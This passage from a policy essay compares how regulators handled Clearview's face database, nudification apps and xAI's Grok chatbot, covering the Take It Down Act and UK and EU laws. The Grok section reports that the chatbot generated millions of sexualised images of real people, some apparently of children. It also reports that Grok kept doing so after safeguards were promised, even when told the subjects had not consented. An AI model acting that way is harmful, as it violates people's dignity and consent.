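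Clearview fails three of Shavell's conditions for relying on liability. It could not pay for the harm, it was beyond the reach of many of its victims, and the cases have been slow and expensive. It knew more than any regulator about what it was building, but liability leads a company to take precautions based on such knowledge only when it expects to pay for the harm. An enforceable American ban on indiscriminate scraping, in force before 2019, might have prevented the database, but legislators would have needed to foresee the business, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

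### Sexual images and the people who share them

Tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent have led legislators to act earlier. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, was one of the first to become widely known. Its creator withdrew it within days of press coverage in June 2019, but copies kept circulating. Unlike Clearview's database, DeepNude was software that other people could download and keep.

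At first, most laws on fake intimate images dealt with publication. In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent, including a fake one, became a specific offence in January 2024 under the Online Safety Act. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member countries to criminalise making and then publishing such fakes, but gives them until June 2027 to do so.

In the United States, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. It made knowingly publishing these images a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. It also gave online platforms a year to set up a complaints system. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalise platforms that fail to do this.

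The removal rule addresses some of the problems that Clearview's victims faced well. The person in the picture doesn't have to identify whoever made it, prove a financial loss or wait for a trial, and the large platforms have offices in the United States and plenty of money. But the victim has to find the image first, and 48 hours is long enough for other people to save it and post it elsewhere. The Act also doesn't prohibit making the image or supplying the software.

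In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California, and one company had agreed to pay $100,000. The case removed some popular services under existing laws, although an anonymous operator can reopen under a new name. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom fined the company behind one nudification site £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check visitors' ages, rather than for the nudification itself.

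### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

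At that rate, Grok would have produced about 545,000 such images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing a reported image. Many, such as pictures of people in swimwear, might not have counted as intimate images under the Act. Even so, a system that relies on victims to report each picture could hardly keep up with that many.

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed on 14 January. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

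X first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of users but let subscribers continue. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people on X to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia later restored access after the company promised safeguards. Blocking the service let these two countries quickly put pressure on a foreign company. European regulators could not do the same to Clearview because it had no public service in Europe to block.

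The promised safeguards were only partly effective. Over the following two weeks, Reuters reporters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images in response to most of their requests, even after they told it that the people pictured had not consented.

Unlike Clearview, X and xAI had millions of users in Europe and a great deal to lose there. That may be why they changed the product within weeks, before any of these investigations could have ended in a fine, but the 3 million images already existed by then.

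### From publication to the tools themselves

Britain gradually extended its criminal law to cover earlier stages of misuse. In February 2026, it became an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent, or to ask someone else to create them, so prosecutors no longer had to show that anyone had shared the image. Parliament had passed the law in 2025, but the government hurried to bring the offence into force after the Grok scandal.

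The government also targeted the software. Its Crime and Policing Bill included an offence of making, possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse material. In December 2025, ministers announced that they would ban nudification tools too. They also proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models could produce abuse material, which would help developers find the problem before release. Testers who generated such material would otherwise have risked committing a crime.

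A ban on tools designed for abuse works well against DeepNude, which had no other purpose, but less well against Grok, whose makers could point to millions of harmless pictures. The American patent exclusion for atomic weapons is likewise less effective against inventions that also have harmless uses.

The EU's ban on nudification tools, in force since 2 December 2026, avoids this weakness because it also covers general image generators released without reasonable precautions. Developers therefore have to consider this misuse before release instead of adding filters after complaints, when the first victims have already been harmed.

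Like the safeguard requirement in the example of the firm with $10 million, this rule lets an authority penalise missing precautions without finding every victim or adding up the harm. It also satisfies Shavell's condition about knowledge better than most early controls do. By 2026, regulators had seen years of nudification apps and knew which precautions could help, experience they lacked when DeepNude appeared.

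Screening AI models before release will not stop everyone from making harmful images. Someone can download an openly available image model, remove its safeguards and run it on a home computer, where neither a platform nor a regulator will see it. Laws against creating and sharing such images are still needed for these cases, but they can be enforced only if the police find out.

In the United States, federal law still focused on the publication of sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, the Senate also voted to let victims sue the people responsible for them. Such lawsuits could compensate a victim whose wealthy former partner made the images, but would be of little use against a teenager with no money or a stranger who can't be identified.

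### Enforcement of the AI Act's first bans

The AI Act's first eight bans are a less encouraging example of acting early, because enforcement began slowly. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules on penalties applied only from 2 August. For those six months, no authority could impose a fine under the Act, although people could ask a national court to enforce the bans. Many EU countries then missed the August deadline for naming their enforcement authorities.

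The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, but no authority announced such a fine in the first year of the bans. The bans may still have worked, since a company that quietly drops an illegal product leaves no enforcement record. Their effect on behaviour is therefore hard to measure, as is the effect of patent exclusions on inventors who never apply.

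Hungary became an early test of the AI Act in March 2025, when it changed its law to let police use face recognition to identify people at banned events, including Pride marches. Rights groups argued that this could breach the Act's ban on identifying people in public in real time. Whether it did depended partly on how quickly the police made a match, because the ban does not cover searches made long after the event. Enforcement is also difficult for a national regulator when the suspected offender is its own government.

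The AI Act's ban on scraping faces may not apply to Clearview. The Act covers a foreign company if it sells an AI system in the EU or if people use the system's output there. Clearview says it has no European customers. If an officer in Texas searches for a German tourist and uses the result in Texas, the Act may not apply, though data protection law may still cover the collection of the tourist's photograph. Even if the Act did apply, a regulator would have the same trouble collecting the fine.

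### Why timing depended on leverage

The Clearview and Grok cases show that an authority needs to be able to take something away from a company. Illinois could threaten Clearview with orders that American courts would enforce, and Indonesia could cut Grok off from its users there. Greece had no such leverage over Clearview and could only fine it. Large fines and detailed rulings did not make up for this, and stricter European rules alone would probably not have changed the result.

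Fast regulation mattered more for fake nude images than for most uses of Clearview's face database. If police stop searching for someone's face, that person is largely safe from future searches, even if the company still holds the data. A later filter or fine does much less for a victim whose fake nude has already spread through a school. A deletion order could not undo Clearview's past searches, but it could prevent most of the harm its database might cause in future.

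The EU's ban on nudification tools came too late for the people whom Grok's users had digitally undressed, but it applies to the next image generator before release. Regulators did not have to predict the harm because they had already seen it in earlier products and knew which precautions were missing. Developers do not need a regulator's approval before release, so the ban relies on companies to check their own products. Its first real test will come when a company releases a model without adequate filters.
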